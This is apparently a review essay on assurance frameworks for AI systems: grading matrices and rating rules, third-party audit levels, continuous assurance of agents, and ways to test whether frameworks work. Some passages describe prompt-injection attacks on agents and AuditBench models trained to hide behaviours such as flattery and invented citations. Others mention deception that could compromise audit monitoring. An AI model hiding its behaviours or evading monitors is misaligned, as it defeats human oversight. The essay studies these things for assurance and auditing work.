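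|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team considered neither the existing method nor any simpler alternative without AI | There is no reason to think the system would beat the existing method in any relevant way |
| 2. Basic | The team considered the existing method as a baseline | There is some reason to think the system would beat the existing method in all key ways, such as speed and scale |
| 3. Intermediate | The team also considered some simple alternatives without AI, in limited depth | There is strong reason to think the system would beat the existing method, and some reason to think it would beat simple alternatives |
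| 4. Industry-Leading | The team explored enough alternatives in great depth | There is strong reason to think the system would beat both the existing method and the alternatives |

If the supermarket's team had only compared the software with how recruiters already choose applicants, its process grade would be Basic. To reach Intermediate, the team would also need to consider something like changing the shift rota. Kim and colleagues wanted the framework to produce concrete advice like this.

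"Outcome" has a broad meaning here. At the value proposition stage, the system doesn't exist yet, so the word can only refer to reasons for expecting a benefit. At later stages, many outcome grades are for plans and arrangements, such as whether the organisation has set up monitoring. Good outcome grades therefore don't necessarily mean that the system has benefited anyone.

The matrix covers how people use a model. A note on experimental design says testing should include both the model and what end-users do with it. The monitoring subcategory covers how users interact with the system and the system's broader effects.

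### Turning 82 grades into one rating

The final report gives one of four ratings to each of the five groups of stages and to the system as a whole:

1. The assessor had inadequate access to evaluate the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system doesn't meet the baseline.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there isn't enough evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

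A group of stages gets a 1 if the assessor can't grade some part of it for lack of access. Otherwise, the lowest grade in the group determines its rating. A Lagging grade leads to a rating of 2, and a Basic grade leads to a 3. If every grade is Intermediate or better, the rating is 4. The system's overall rating is the lowest of the five group ratings. If the assessor has full access, the whole procedure therefore reduces to a short formula:

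overall rating = the lowest of the 82 grades + 1, up to a maximum of 4

The formula above is the more plausible reading of the published rule, which is slightly ambiguous because it applies to subcategory grades "for both process and output". This wording could also mean that process and outcome must both be Lagging before the rating falls to 2, but then a subcategory with a 4 for process and a 1 for outcome would fit none of the rules.

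Suppose the team carefully planned a trial in which the supermarket chain used its hiring software in half its shops for a year. Of 1,000 people hired with the software, 510 stayed at least six months, compared with 500 of 1,000 hired in the usual way. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives little reason to think the software keeps staff longer.

| Stages | Lowest process grade | Lowest outcome grade | Rating |
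|---|---|---|---|
| Value proposition and problem formulation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Data collection and processing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Statistical modelling | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Testing and validation | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Deployment and monitoring | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Whole system** | | | **2** |

The data gets a 2 for outcome because the chain knows how long people stayed only if it hired them. In testing, every process grade is a 4, but the comparison with the usual method gets a 1 for outcome. The software's overall rating is therefore 2, even if all the other grades are 3 or 4.

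An average would have hidden this problem. Only two of the 82 grades are below 3, so the average would be at least 2.96, which looks close to Intermediate. Using the lowest grade is right for a retailer thinking of buying the software, because it prevents good meetings and thorough records from making up for a product that doesn't work.

The rating is less fair to the team. If the team had never compared the software with the usual method, it would have received the Lagging grade for process instead, and the overall rating would still have been 2. The team therefore gets no credit in the overall rating for running the trial that exposed the problem. Its process grades do show the difference, but readers will see this only in the detailed table.

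The recommendations are also less useful here. Under the template, the assessor bases them on the matrix's description of the next grade up. For the failed comparison, that means recommending that the team find some reason to think the software works better than the usual method. This sets a goal without explaining how to reach it, when the best advice might be to drop the software and fix the rota.

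Kim and colleagues do not claim that good process causes good outcomes, so it makes sense to grade the two separately. If assessors used the matrix on many systems, researchers could study how often the two sets of grades agree. Different people would have to grade process and outcomes, though, because an assessor who has just heard about a well-run project may judge its results more kindly.

### How much depends on the assessor

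If the software also halves the time recruiters spend on each application, the outcome fits neither of the two lowest grades. The software is better than the usual method in one way, which rules out Lagging, but not in all key ways, which Basic requires. A strict assessor might still choose Lagging, which leads to an overall rating of 2, while a lenient one might choose Basic, which raises the rating to 3, enough to meet the baseline.

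With 82 grades, there are many chances for this to happen. Imagine a system that deserves no Lagging grades and an assessor who wrongly gives one 1% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99⁸² ≈ 56%

So a fairly reliable assessor would give this system a 2 more often than not. Real mistakes would probably cluster, which would make a 2 less likely, and the organisation could challenge a grade that looked wrong. Errors in the other direction matter less, because overlooking a Lagging grade raises the overall rating only if there are no others.

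Much of the matrix's wording is open to interpretation, although Kim and colleagues hope it leaves "minimal ambiguity". A project's technical feasibility is Basic if the team must take "many steps" to achieve it and Intermediate if it must take "some steps". An Intermediate process considers all the likely and highly harmful risks, while an Industry-Leading process considers "a sufficient number" of the potential risks, and it isn't obvious which is harder.

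The grade descriptions also contain plain mistakes. In four of the five groups of stages, the top outcome grade for consultation describes a team that has *not* used any of the input it received. No sensible assessor would apply this literally, but someone grading real evidence with these descriptions would probably have noticed the error, and Kim and colleagues didn't collect evidence of outcomes in their pilots.

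They accept that assessors will need judgement to adapt the questions and definitions to each organisation, and they think training and certification should develop this skill. Some of the experts they interviewed expected assessors to be inconsistent. Training would help, as would clearer boundaries between the grades that determine the headline result.

### Equal weights

Kim and colleagues designed the subcategories to suit any use of AI and to count equally, which makes systems easier to compare. But because the subcategories count equally and the lowest grade determines the rating, a low grade in any one of them can lower the whole system's rating.

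Suppose the supermarket has no policy on sharing its dataset, and the hospital in the earlier triage example has no plan for switching off a harmful model. Each would get a Lagging grade and an overall rating of 2, but the hospital's omission is far more dangerous. An assessor could avoid rating them equally by deciding which subcategories are critical for each system before seeing any evidence. Ratings would then be harder to compare across systems but would better reflect the risk.

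Consultation and documentation get extra attention. Both appear in all five groups of stages, and together they account for 20 of the 82 grades. This suits a framework meant to include people whom other tools neglect, although those people get very few of the interview questions.

### What the top rating allows

The overall rating doesn't distinguish between Intermediate and Industry-Leading grades. A system with 82 Intermediate grades gets a 4, the same as a system with 82 Industry-Leading ones.

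Some of the Intermediate descriptions are weak for a rating that is supposed to indicate best practice. One describes a system that meets "most relevant regulatory standards", so a system that breaks a regulation could still get the top rating. Another describes a project whose benefits seem plausible but might not be realistic. Kim and colleagues separately tell assessors to check regulatory compliance, but the rating rule doesn't include the result.

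The recommendations are similarly limited. Kim and colleagues say these should help organisations progress to the Industry-Leading grade, but the template only includes recommendations for moving from Lagging to Basic and from Basic to Intermediate.

### Where the baseline comes from

The matrix's Basic column lists what Kim and colleagues consider the minimum expectations for an AI system. They based it on the tools surveyed by Ojewale's and Kuehnert's teams and on their own experience of building AI systems for organisations. These are reasonable starting points, but neither establishes what most of the industry expects. The baseline for the value proposition stage probably depends more on the researchers' experience, because they had so few tools to draw on for that stage.

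Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) developed Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* differently, using interviews and focus groups with more than 90 responsible AI specialists and practitioners to define 24 dimensions of maturity and the levels within each. This gives the model a broader basis in practice. But it assesses a whole organisation rather than one system, and practitioners' views don't show which practices lead to better results.

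Kim and colleagues call their standards an initial attempt, and that seems fair. A rating of 2 means a system falls short of their baseline, which other experts might set higher or lower. But the report template refers to "baseline industry expectations", and a reader could easily take this to mean an agreed standard.

### When the assessor can't see enough

If lack of access prevents the assessor from giving even one grade, the whole system gets a 1. This stops a company from improving its rating by withholding a bad test result. But a company that refuses to show anything gets the same rating as one that has lost a single file. The rule could also distract from a serious problem. If the assessor finds that the hiring software doesn't work and the chain also withholds its source code, the main reported finding is still inadequate access.

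Brundage and colleagues treat access differently, because their assurance levels depend on how much an auditor examined. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks testing a system through its ordinary interface, with limited private information. At the third of the four levels, auditors stay for several years and can inspect a model's internal workings and investigate any area of concern.

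This lets an auditor report both that a system met the baseline in everything they saw and that they saw little. Kim and colleagues combine those two judgements in one number. Separate scales would be more informative, though a company might advertise the good finding and leave out how shallow the audit was.

The rating rule also has no category for work that hasn't happened yet. Kim and colleagues recommend an assessment after each stage if possible, especially early on, when problems are cheaper to fix. But a system that hasn't launched has no deployment outcomes to grade. The assessor could then rate only the finished stages and leave out the overall rating, which would be more accurate than giving a 1 for inadequate access.

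### Who paid for the framework

Some of the funding came through Carnegie Mellon's Digital Transformation and Innovation Center, which the accounting firm PwC sponsors. The university says the centre launched in 2017 and looks for solutions to business challenges. PwC's *Digital Transformation and Innovation Center* page says the research addresses problems facing its clients and society.

The US standards institute NIST and a Carnegie Mellon centre for measuring and testing AI also funded the work. Carnegie Mellon University announced in September 2024 that NIST had awarded it $6 million to set up the centre.

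PwC has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues want trained specialists and outside organisations to carry out AI assessments, much as large firms audit company accounts, and PwC already sells that kind of work. This doesn't show that PwC influenced the design or the findings, but it makes it more important that people with no stake in the market test the framework. They can start with the questions, matrix and report template, which are all online.

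## Systems built on other companies' models, and AI agents

The nine lifecycle stages are easiest to assess when one organisation carries out all of them, as the supermarket did. Many companies instead build on a general-purpose model, which its developer trains for a wide range of tasks and sells to many customers over the internet. These customers usually can't see the training data or inspect the model. AI agents are also harder to assess because they use software tools to take actions as well as producing text.

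Suppose an online furniture shop builds an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent looks up orders, examines photos of damaged goods and issues refunds of up to £50 without human approval. The shop wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the order system, but pays another company for the model.

| Stage | What happened | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | The shop decided that an agent would serve customers better than a larger call centre | Shop |
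| Problem formulation | The shop decided which refunds the agent may give. The developer had already decided which requests the model should refuse | Both |
| Data collection | The developer gathered the training data. The shop supplied its returns policy | Mostly the developer |
| Data processing | The developer filtered the training data. The shop made its policy searchable | Mostly the developer |
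| Statistical modelling | The developer trained the model | Developer |
| Testing | The developer tested the model. The shop tested whether the agent finds the right order | Both, separately |
| Validation | The developer judged the model fit to sell. The shop judged the agent fit to give refunds | Both, separately |
| Deployment | The shop set the agent's permissions and decided when it must pass a customer to staff | Shop |
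| Monitoring | The shop records conversations and refunds. The developer knows when it changes the model | Both, separately |

Kim and colleagues' rating rule would require an assessor to give this agent the lowest rating, for inadequate access, unless the developer cooperated. The same would be true of any other product built on the same model, however careful its makers had been. The six roles also don't clearly describe the shop's job, and some experts have suggested adding an "integrator" role for it.

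The developer can also change or withdraw the model after the assessment. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentinian financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

### What audits of combined systems cover

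Aircraft makers have long audited system integration, the process of getting separately built parts to work together. Davis and colleagues looked for similar audits of AI systems. They started with 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates, and narrowed these to 58.

Most of these documents describe possible audits rather than completed ones, with 38 of the 58 proposing or outlining an approach instead of applying an existing one. The paper gives this share as 65.5% in its results and "over 66%" in its discussion. Over half name no auditor, and at most two (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

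The figure for auditors may understate how organised the field is, since a document can explain who does the work without using the word "auditor". The November 2024 search also covered mainly academic databases, so it would have missed many commercial audits and most work on recent agents. But the conclusion would change only if a newer or broader search found many completed, independent audits.

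Davis and colleagues identify three places where integration can fail. At the furniture shop, the order system might pass the model a date in the wrong format, which is a failure between components. Staff might approve whatever the agent suggests, which is a failure between the system and its surroundings. The general-purpose model might also behave in ways the shop's own software can't handle, which is a failure between two AI systems.

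The documents in the review offered the least help with failures between AI systems. Only 29.3% of them dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and those that did usually assessed the developer's model and the customer's product separately. The two companies rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other. In one audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, reliance on outside partners for data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

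### Auditing the model's developer

Brundage and colleagues propose third-party audits that would examine the part of the work that customers can't see. The audits would cover the whole company, because a company can have one well-controlled product and a riskier system elsewhere. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) support quite different conclusions.

| Level | Typical access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss |
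|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of querying several versions of a model, with some internal documents and interviews | Tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to model internals, samples of training and test records, and staff from several departments | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
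| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

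At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of what it does. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor checks that the model being examined is the one customers receive, and the furniture shop needs that check to rely on the result.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples.

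Independent evaluators' access may be improving. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, the heads of leading AI companies have committed to giving them access similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These would start with how developers monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. Such assessments would be valuable, but they wouldn't show the furniture shop whether its agent gives refunds to the right people.

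The AAL scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusions. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes these audits and is planning pilots, although he says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it isn't mainly trying to be an auditor. Testing the methods is more urgent because some laws will require audits of frontier developers.

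The audits would leave out companies that only deploy other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses. Auditing the model alone isn't enough, because a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary conversation may still cause harm once it can use tools and work through a long series of steps.

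### Continuous assurance of agents

The furniture shop might change its agent's instructions every week, so an annual audit would soon be out of date. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes recalculating the assurance continuously. It takes the idea from cybersecurity, where "posture" means an up-to-date picture of how well an organisation's protections are working.

An organisation using TAIP starts with a claim about its system. It divides the claim into objectives, lists the risks to each objective, and connects each risk to pass-or-fail tests. Software calculates each test's pass rate and combines the results into a weighted average for each risk, then each objective, then the whole claim. At every step, it compares the score with a minimum the organisation has chosen. It can repeat the calculation on a schedule or whenever something changes.

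Lupo and colleagues demonstrate this with a fictitious firm of 2,000 people that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. The firm claims that both maintain "data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle".

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Resistance to attack | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Fail |
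| **Whole claim** | | **0.818** | **0.80** | **"Green with Exceptions"** |

The total is a weighted average:

(0.60 × 0.85) + (0.40 × 0.77) = 0.818

The agent fails on resistance to attack partly because a red-teaming tool gets malicious instructions past it in three of ten attempts. The claim is that the system has both data protection and resistance to attack, but because the scores are averaged, good data protection can make up for weak resistance. With a perfect data protection score of 1 and the other test results unchanged, the claim would still pass even if 84% of the red-teaming attacks succeeded.

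Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, but reply that the failed part stays visible and the firm must fix it. This helps anyone who reads the details, but a busy board may see only that the result is green. The colour also depends on where the firm sets its limits. In the paper's simpler example, any score from 0.80 to 0.90 is amber. For a claim that needs every part to be true, it would be safer to use the lowest result, as Kim and colleagues do.

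The Copilot example uses an invented firm, so it shows how the calculation works but doesn't test whether the calculation makes an agent safer. All seven of its tests also rely on Microsoft's own tools to assess a Microsoft product. TAIP doesn't check the quality of such tests.

The other evidence is a comparison of TAIP with 13 existing frameworks, including SMACTR and NIST's risk management framework. Lupo and colleagues rated each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, and only TAIP reached level 4 on all three. But they designed the scale around continuous assurance and rated their own framework on it, which they acknowledge could have favoured TAIP. The comparison does support the narrower point that older frameworks rely heavily on documents and contain little about collecting evidence automatically.

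Continuous checks also need clear rules to check against. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that lists what a deployed agent may do, must not do and must refer to a person. In a banking example, the agent may make a low-risk payment of up to 2,000 to someone the customer has paid before. If a first payment to someone is 1,000 or more, the agent must refer it to a person, and it must not pay anyone under sanctions. Each card has a version number and specifies which records to keep, so an auditor can compare the agent's actions with the rules in force at the time.

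These sample rules don't cover a first payment of 500 to a new person, so a real card would need another rule or a safe default. Having separate software enforce the card would also be wise, because an attacker might persuade the agent to ignore its instructions. Mavračić gives worked examples from banking, healthcare and defence, but no results from live use.

### Reusing a developer's assurance

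Customers would waste effort if each audited the same developer. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for companies that build applications on other companies' models, tells auditors to collect existing assurance reports and check whether they cover risks specific to AI. A supplier's valid security certificate may not cover whether its model invents information, such as a returns policy. The Alliance's companion *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes the customer responsible for controlling the risks within its own organisation.

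The furniture shop can reasonably reuse findings about the developer that are the same for every customer, such as whether it protects customer data or ran the safety tests it published. Findings about the model's behaviour are harder to reuse, because they depend on the version, the settings and the task. None of the shop's suppliers can tell it whether the complete agent works.

To find that out, the shop tests the agent on 1,000 past conversations, and it wrongly gives a refund in five of them, or 0.5%. At that rate, the shop can expect about 100 wrong refunds in a month of 20,000 conversations, costing at most £5,000. Three kinds of change could make this estimate useless.

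The developer releases a new version of the model that is more eager to please, and the agent now gives 20 wrong refunds in the same 1,000 conversations. The expected monthly cost rises to as much as £20,000, although the shop has changed nothing. Staying on a fixed version helps if the developer allows it, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently when a company changes its filters, its hidden instructions or the way it divides requests between models. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lose its status when these change significantly. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count as significant.

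**New tools and permissions.** The shop keeps the original model but raises the refund limit to £500. At the same error rate, wrong refunds could cost £50,000 a month, and the rate will probably rise because bigger refunds attract more determined fraudsters. If the shop also lets the agent change delivery addresses, someone could get it to redirect another customer's order to them. The original trial didn't test for this, and the developer's audit couldn't have.

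**Customers may use a system in ways the model's developer never tested.** Suppose a parent sends a shop's AI assistant a photo of a cot with a missing bolt and asks whether it's safe to use tonight. The developer may have tested the model on general safety questions, but not on this shop's cots, and the shop tested only refunds. A wrong answer could do far more harm than a wrong refund. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. In this case, the developer's and the shop's assessments could easily both miss the harm, even if each was sound.

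In principle, the shop wouldn't have to start again after every change. The developer could guarantee a specific behaviour under stated conditions, and the shop could record which of its own claims rely on that guarantee. When the developer replaced the model, the shop would need new evidence only for those claims. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for AI that controls physical machines, treats such partial reassessment as an open challenge. It is difficult partly because a new general-purpose model may differ from the old one in ways its developer hasn't noticed. For now, it is safer for the shop to rerun all its tests whenever the model changes, which takes fairly little work once it has automated them. When it adds a tool or a new use, it also has to write new tests.

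## What it takes to show that a framework works

Many of the frameworks described so far come with an invented example, such as SMACTR's smile detector or the firm with a PolicyHelper agent. These examples show readers how to follow a procedure, but they can't show that it works, because its designers chose both the problem and the outcome.

"Works" can also mean several different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

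| Claim about a framework | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It is needed | Existing tools and ordinary management miss problems that matter |
| It is complete | For each of a set of past AI failures that its designers didn't use, it has a question that should have exposed the cause |
| It is usable | The intended assessors can finish an assessment correctly, in the time they have, without the designers' help |
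| It gives consistent results | Assessors who work separately give the same system the same grades |
| It helps assessors find real problems | They find faults that someone else has already confirmed, and raise few false alarms |
| It improves systems | Systems end up better than they would have been without it |

The last claim is the hardest to support, and evidence for the others isn't enough to establish it. Two assessors can agree and both be wrong, or they can correctly identify a problem that the company then ignores.

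Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of necessity, soundness, usability and effectiveness. Under effectiveness, they include diagnosing problems, suggesting solutions and improving an organisation's practices. Distinguishing these matters because a short pilot can produce a diagnosis, while an improvement may take years to appear. Kim and colleagues say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

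### Efficacy, effectiveness and validity

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) borrows several terms that researchers use to evaluate new treatments and teaching methods. Efficacy is the extent to which something produces the intended result under ideal conditions, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so in a real setting.

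Suppose researchers train a few assessors and give them a week with the supermarket's complete records. The assessors discover that recruiters are passing over applicants with gaps in their employment. This is evidence of efficacy. Evidence of effectiveness would require ordinary assessors to find the problem in a busy month with some of the records missing, and the chain to change what its recruiters do.

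Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that one thing caused another. If the chain has an assessment in March and its invitation rates even out by June, the assessment may be the cause. But if a new head of recruitment also removed employment dates from the forms in April, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

External validity is how far a finding applies to people and places outside the study. A supermarket that volunteers for a study probably cares about the result, so the same framework might achieve less at a reluctant company or in a hospital. Ecological validity, one part of external validity, is how closely a study's conditions resemble actual use.

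Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly give a tool to half the participants and keep everything else the same, but the participants don't face launch dates or sceptical managers. Real teams studied over a year do face those pressures, but many other things can also affect the results. Berman and colleagues suggest making narrower claims, so that a study of one kind of company supports a conclusion about that kind of company only.

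### How many tools anyone has tested

Of the 226 tools in the survey by Kuehnert and colleagues, 82 (36.3%) were validated. The paper reports the rest as "151 of 226, 63.7%", but 151 is probably a slip for 144, which is both 63.7% of 226 and the number left after subtracting 82.

The 36.3% figure is generous because it counts slight checks, such as the two hypothetical cases used for model cards. But it may also miss some validation, because Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at what each tool's own documentation mentions. Other researchers may have tested a tool later, as happened with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, though Kuehnert and colleagues doubt that busy organisations would look for those studies.

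Berman and colleagues examined the quality of the testing. They chose 27 tools from an initial list of 243, aiming for variety, and read 37 publications that discussed how people had evaluated them. Nine publications reported workshops, seven reported worked examples, seven used a survey to follow up another activity, and four used illustrative case studies. There were also a few interviews, focus groups, stand-alone surveys and think-aloud sessions. In three publications, the tool's developers described their own experience of using it.

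Only four of the 37 discussed effectiveness directly, and none established it. Two reported "initial effectiveness", one from a classroom and the other from a series of pilot workshops. A third attributed a societal impact to its workshop guide's effectiveness, and the fourth noted that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

Berman and colleagues collected their sample in late 2022 and did not intend it to be representative. Companies may also have run tests that they never published. But a newer and much larger review found a similar shortage of experiments. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covered 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them. Three studies used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at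 work, and two ran controlled experiments.

That review covered how practitioners work, so it would have missed any test of a tool done without them. It reports that companies have adopted more responsible AI tools and policies since 2023. But adoption is weak evidence of effectiveness, since a company can adopt a tool because customers or regulators expect it to. There doesn't yet seem to be a randomised trial of an end-to-end framework.

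### Why a usable tool can change nothing

A tool that nobody can use won't help, so it makes sense to test usability early. But some of what makes a tool easy to use can also make it ineffective.

Designers often try to fit a tool into teams' existing practices, even though they usually build it because those practices don't produce fair or accountable systems. If a datasheet takes ten minutes and never delays a launch, engineers may like it because it changes so little. Convenience can also lead people to trust a result they haven't understood. One publication in Berman and colleagues' sample compared an automated tool with an interactive one and warned that automation might save time but reduce the user's understanding.

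Most of the evaluations also studied one person at a time. An engineer may easily find a fairness problem in a test session, but then return to a team whose manager won't pay to fix it. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

Berman and colleagues recommend writing down a "theory of change", the steps by which using a tool is supposed to lead to the intended result. For example, a datasheet can prevent a bad choice of data only if the people who assembled the data record its limits correctly and later users read the datasheet before choosing. Researchers can check each of these steps.

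For an end-to-end framework, the steps might look like this. Assessors find 80% of a system's serious problems, the company tries to fix half of those, and three-quarters of the repairs work:

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.30

The company therefore fixes 30% of the serious problems. Raising the assessors' success rate from 80% to 90% would increase that share only to about 34%, while persuading the company to act on 80% of the findings would increase it to 48%. Better interview questions may therefore matter less than who receives the report and whether they have to respond to it.

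At worst, a company carries out an assessment instead of making improvements. Deng, Balayn and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. They cite Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Vague legal duties encouraged firms to create formal procedures, which courts could treat as evidence of good faith even when the firms' practices hadn't changed. Users surveyed about such procedures would probably still rate them as quite usable.

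### Planting known faults

Testing whether assessors find real problems is easier than testing whether systems improve, because researchers can plant faults in a system and count how many the assessors find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it used ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the investigated model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

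Some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, failed to pick out the useful results, or failed to interpret the evidence it saw. This is a small example of the gap between efficacy and effectiveness. A human assessor with a long questionnaire could easily have the same problems.

The agent could make ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so the score doesn't penalise false alarms. A test of an assurance framework should penalise them, because a company that spends months on nine false alarms may never get to the real problem.

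Researchers also have to check that the planted fault is there. If it hardly ever appears, an assessor who correctly reports nothing gets marked as wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, passing a model only if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more than the untrained model did, which is an easier test to pass.

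To test an end-to-end framework, someone could prepare the complete records of a fictional hiring system and plant faults in them. The code might count staff who transfer between shops as people who quit, the minutes might show that nobody consulted recruiters, and the monitoring plan might name a manager who has left. One group of assessors would look for the faults using the framework, and another would rely on experience. The framework's designer shouldn't plant the faults, because they would tend to choose ones that its questions already cover. The study could involve a few dozen assessors and take weeks, but it couldn't show whether a real company would fix the faults its assessors found.

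### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which participants receive the framework. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in every other respect, including ones nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in results is probably due to the framework.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested ways to reduce bias in a trial with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information on a job application. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample, and a second received data without that flaw. A third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. A fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the flaw.

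The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, and on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

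Cowgill and colleagues measured what people built, so they could see that the guide often failed. A usability study might instead have found that engineers considered it clear and helpful. The result for engineers who understood the guide is less certain than the others, because understanding wasn't randomly assigned and those engineers may simply have been more skilled. About 80% of the participants did the task as graded homework for a university course, with no product manager to persuade.

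A trial of a whole framework would be harder to run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives advice on trials in which one group uses an AI tool and the other doesn't, and much of it applies here. The comparison group may get hold of the tool anyway, which is quite likely with a framework that anyone can download. Researchers should define in advance what counts as using the framework, and collect interviews and records that help explain the result. The companies will know which group they are in, but researchers can keep this from the people who judge the systems at the end.

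### How large a trial would need to be

Suppose that companies currently fix all the serious problems in 50% of their AI systems within a year, and a framework would raise this to 70%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large (the trial's power). They also want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level). The standard formula for the number of systems in each group is:

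*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the improvement squared.

This assumes that the systems are unrelated. In practice, researchers would assign whole organisations to a group, because a team that learned from the framework would talk to its colleagues. Systems from one organisation share leaders, staff and budgets, so a fifth system from the same company adds less information than one from somewhere new. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if systems from the same organisation are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same result. With five systems per organisation and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed is:

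91 × (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2) = 91 × 1.8 ≈ 164

That means 33 organisations in each group, or 66 organisations and 330 systems altogether. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two systems.

The 50%, the 70% and the 0.2 are assumptions, and less favourable ones quickly raise the number of organisations needed. If a quarter of the organisations in the framework group never used it, the overall improvement would shrink from 20 percentage points to 15, and each group would need 61 organisations. If the framework produced an improvement of only 10 points, each group would need 139. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore poor evidence that a framework doesn't work.

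The outcome also needs a careful definition. Suppose a system counts as a success only if its team fixes every serious problem the review finds. A team that finds two problems in an ordinary review and fixes both would succeed, while a team that finds six with the framework and fixes five would fail despite fixing more. To avoid this, the same outside inspectors should list the problems in every system without knowing which group it belongs to. They would have to tell companies about any dangerous problems, though. This would help the comparison companies improve too, so the trial would understate the framework's benefit.

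### Staggered introduction and difference-in-differences

Companies may refuse to join a trial if they might never receive the framework, so researchers can give it to all of them at different times. If 30 companies want an assessment and the assessors can take on ten every six months, the researchers can draw lots for the order. The 20 companies still waiting serve as the comparison group during the first six months, and the last ten do during the next six.

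The analysis has to compare companies in the same period. More companies use the framework as time passes, so if a new law improved everyone's systems halfway through, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the law's effect look like the framework's.

When researchers can't control who gets the framework, they can still use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes among companies that adopted it with the change among those that didn't.

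| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted the framework | 50% | 68% | +18 points |
| Companies that did not | 48% | 58% | +10 points |

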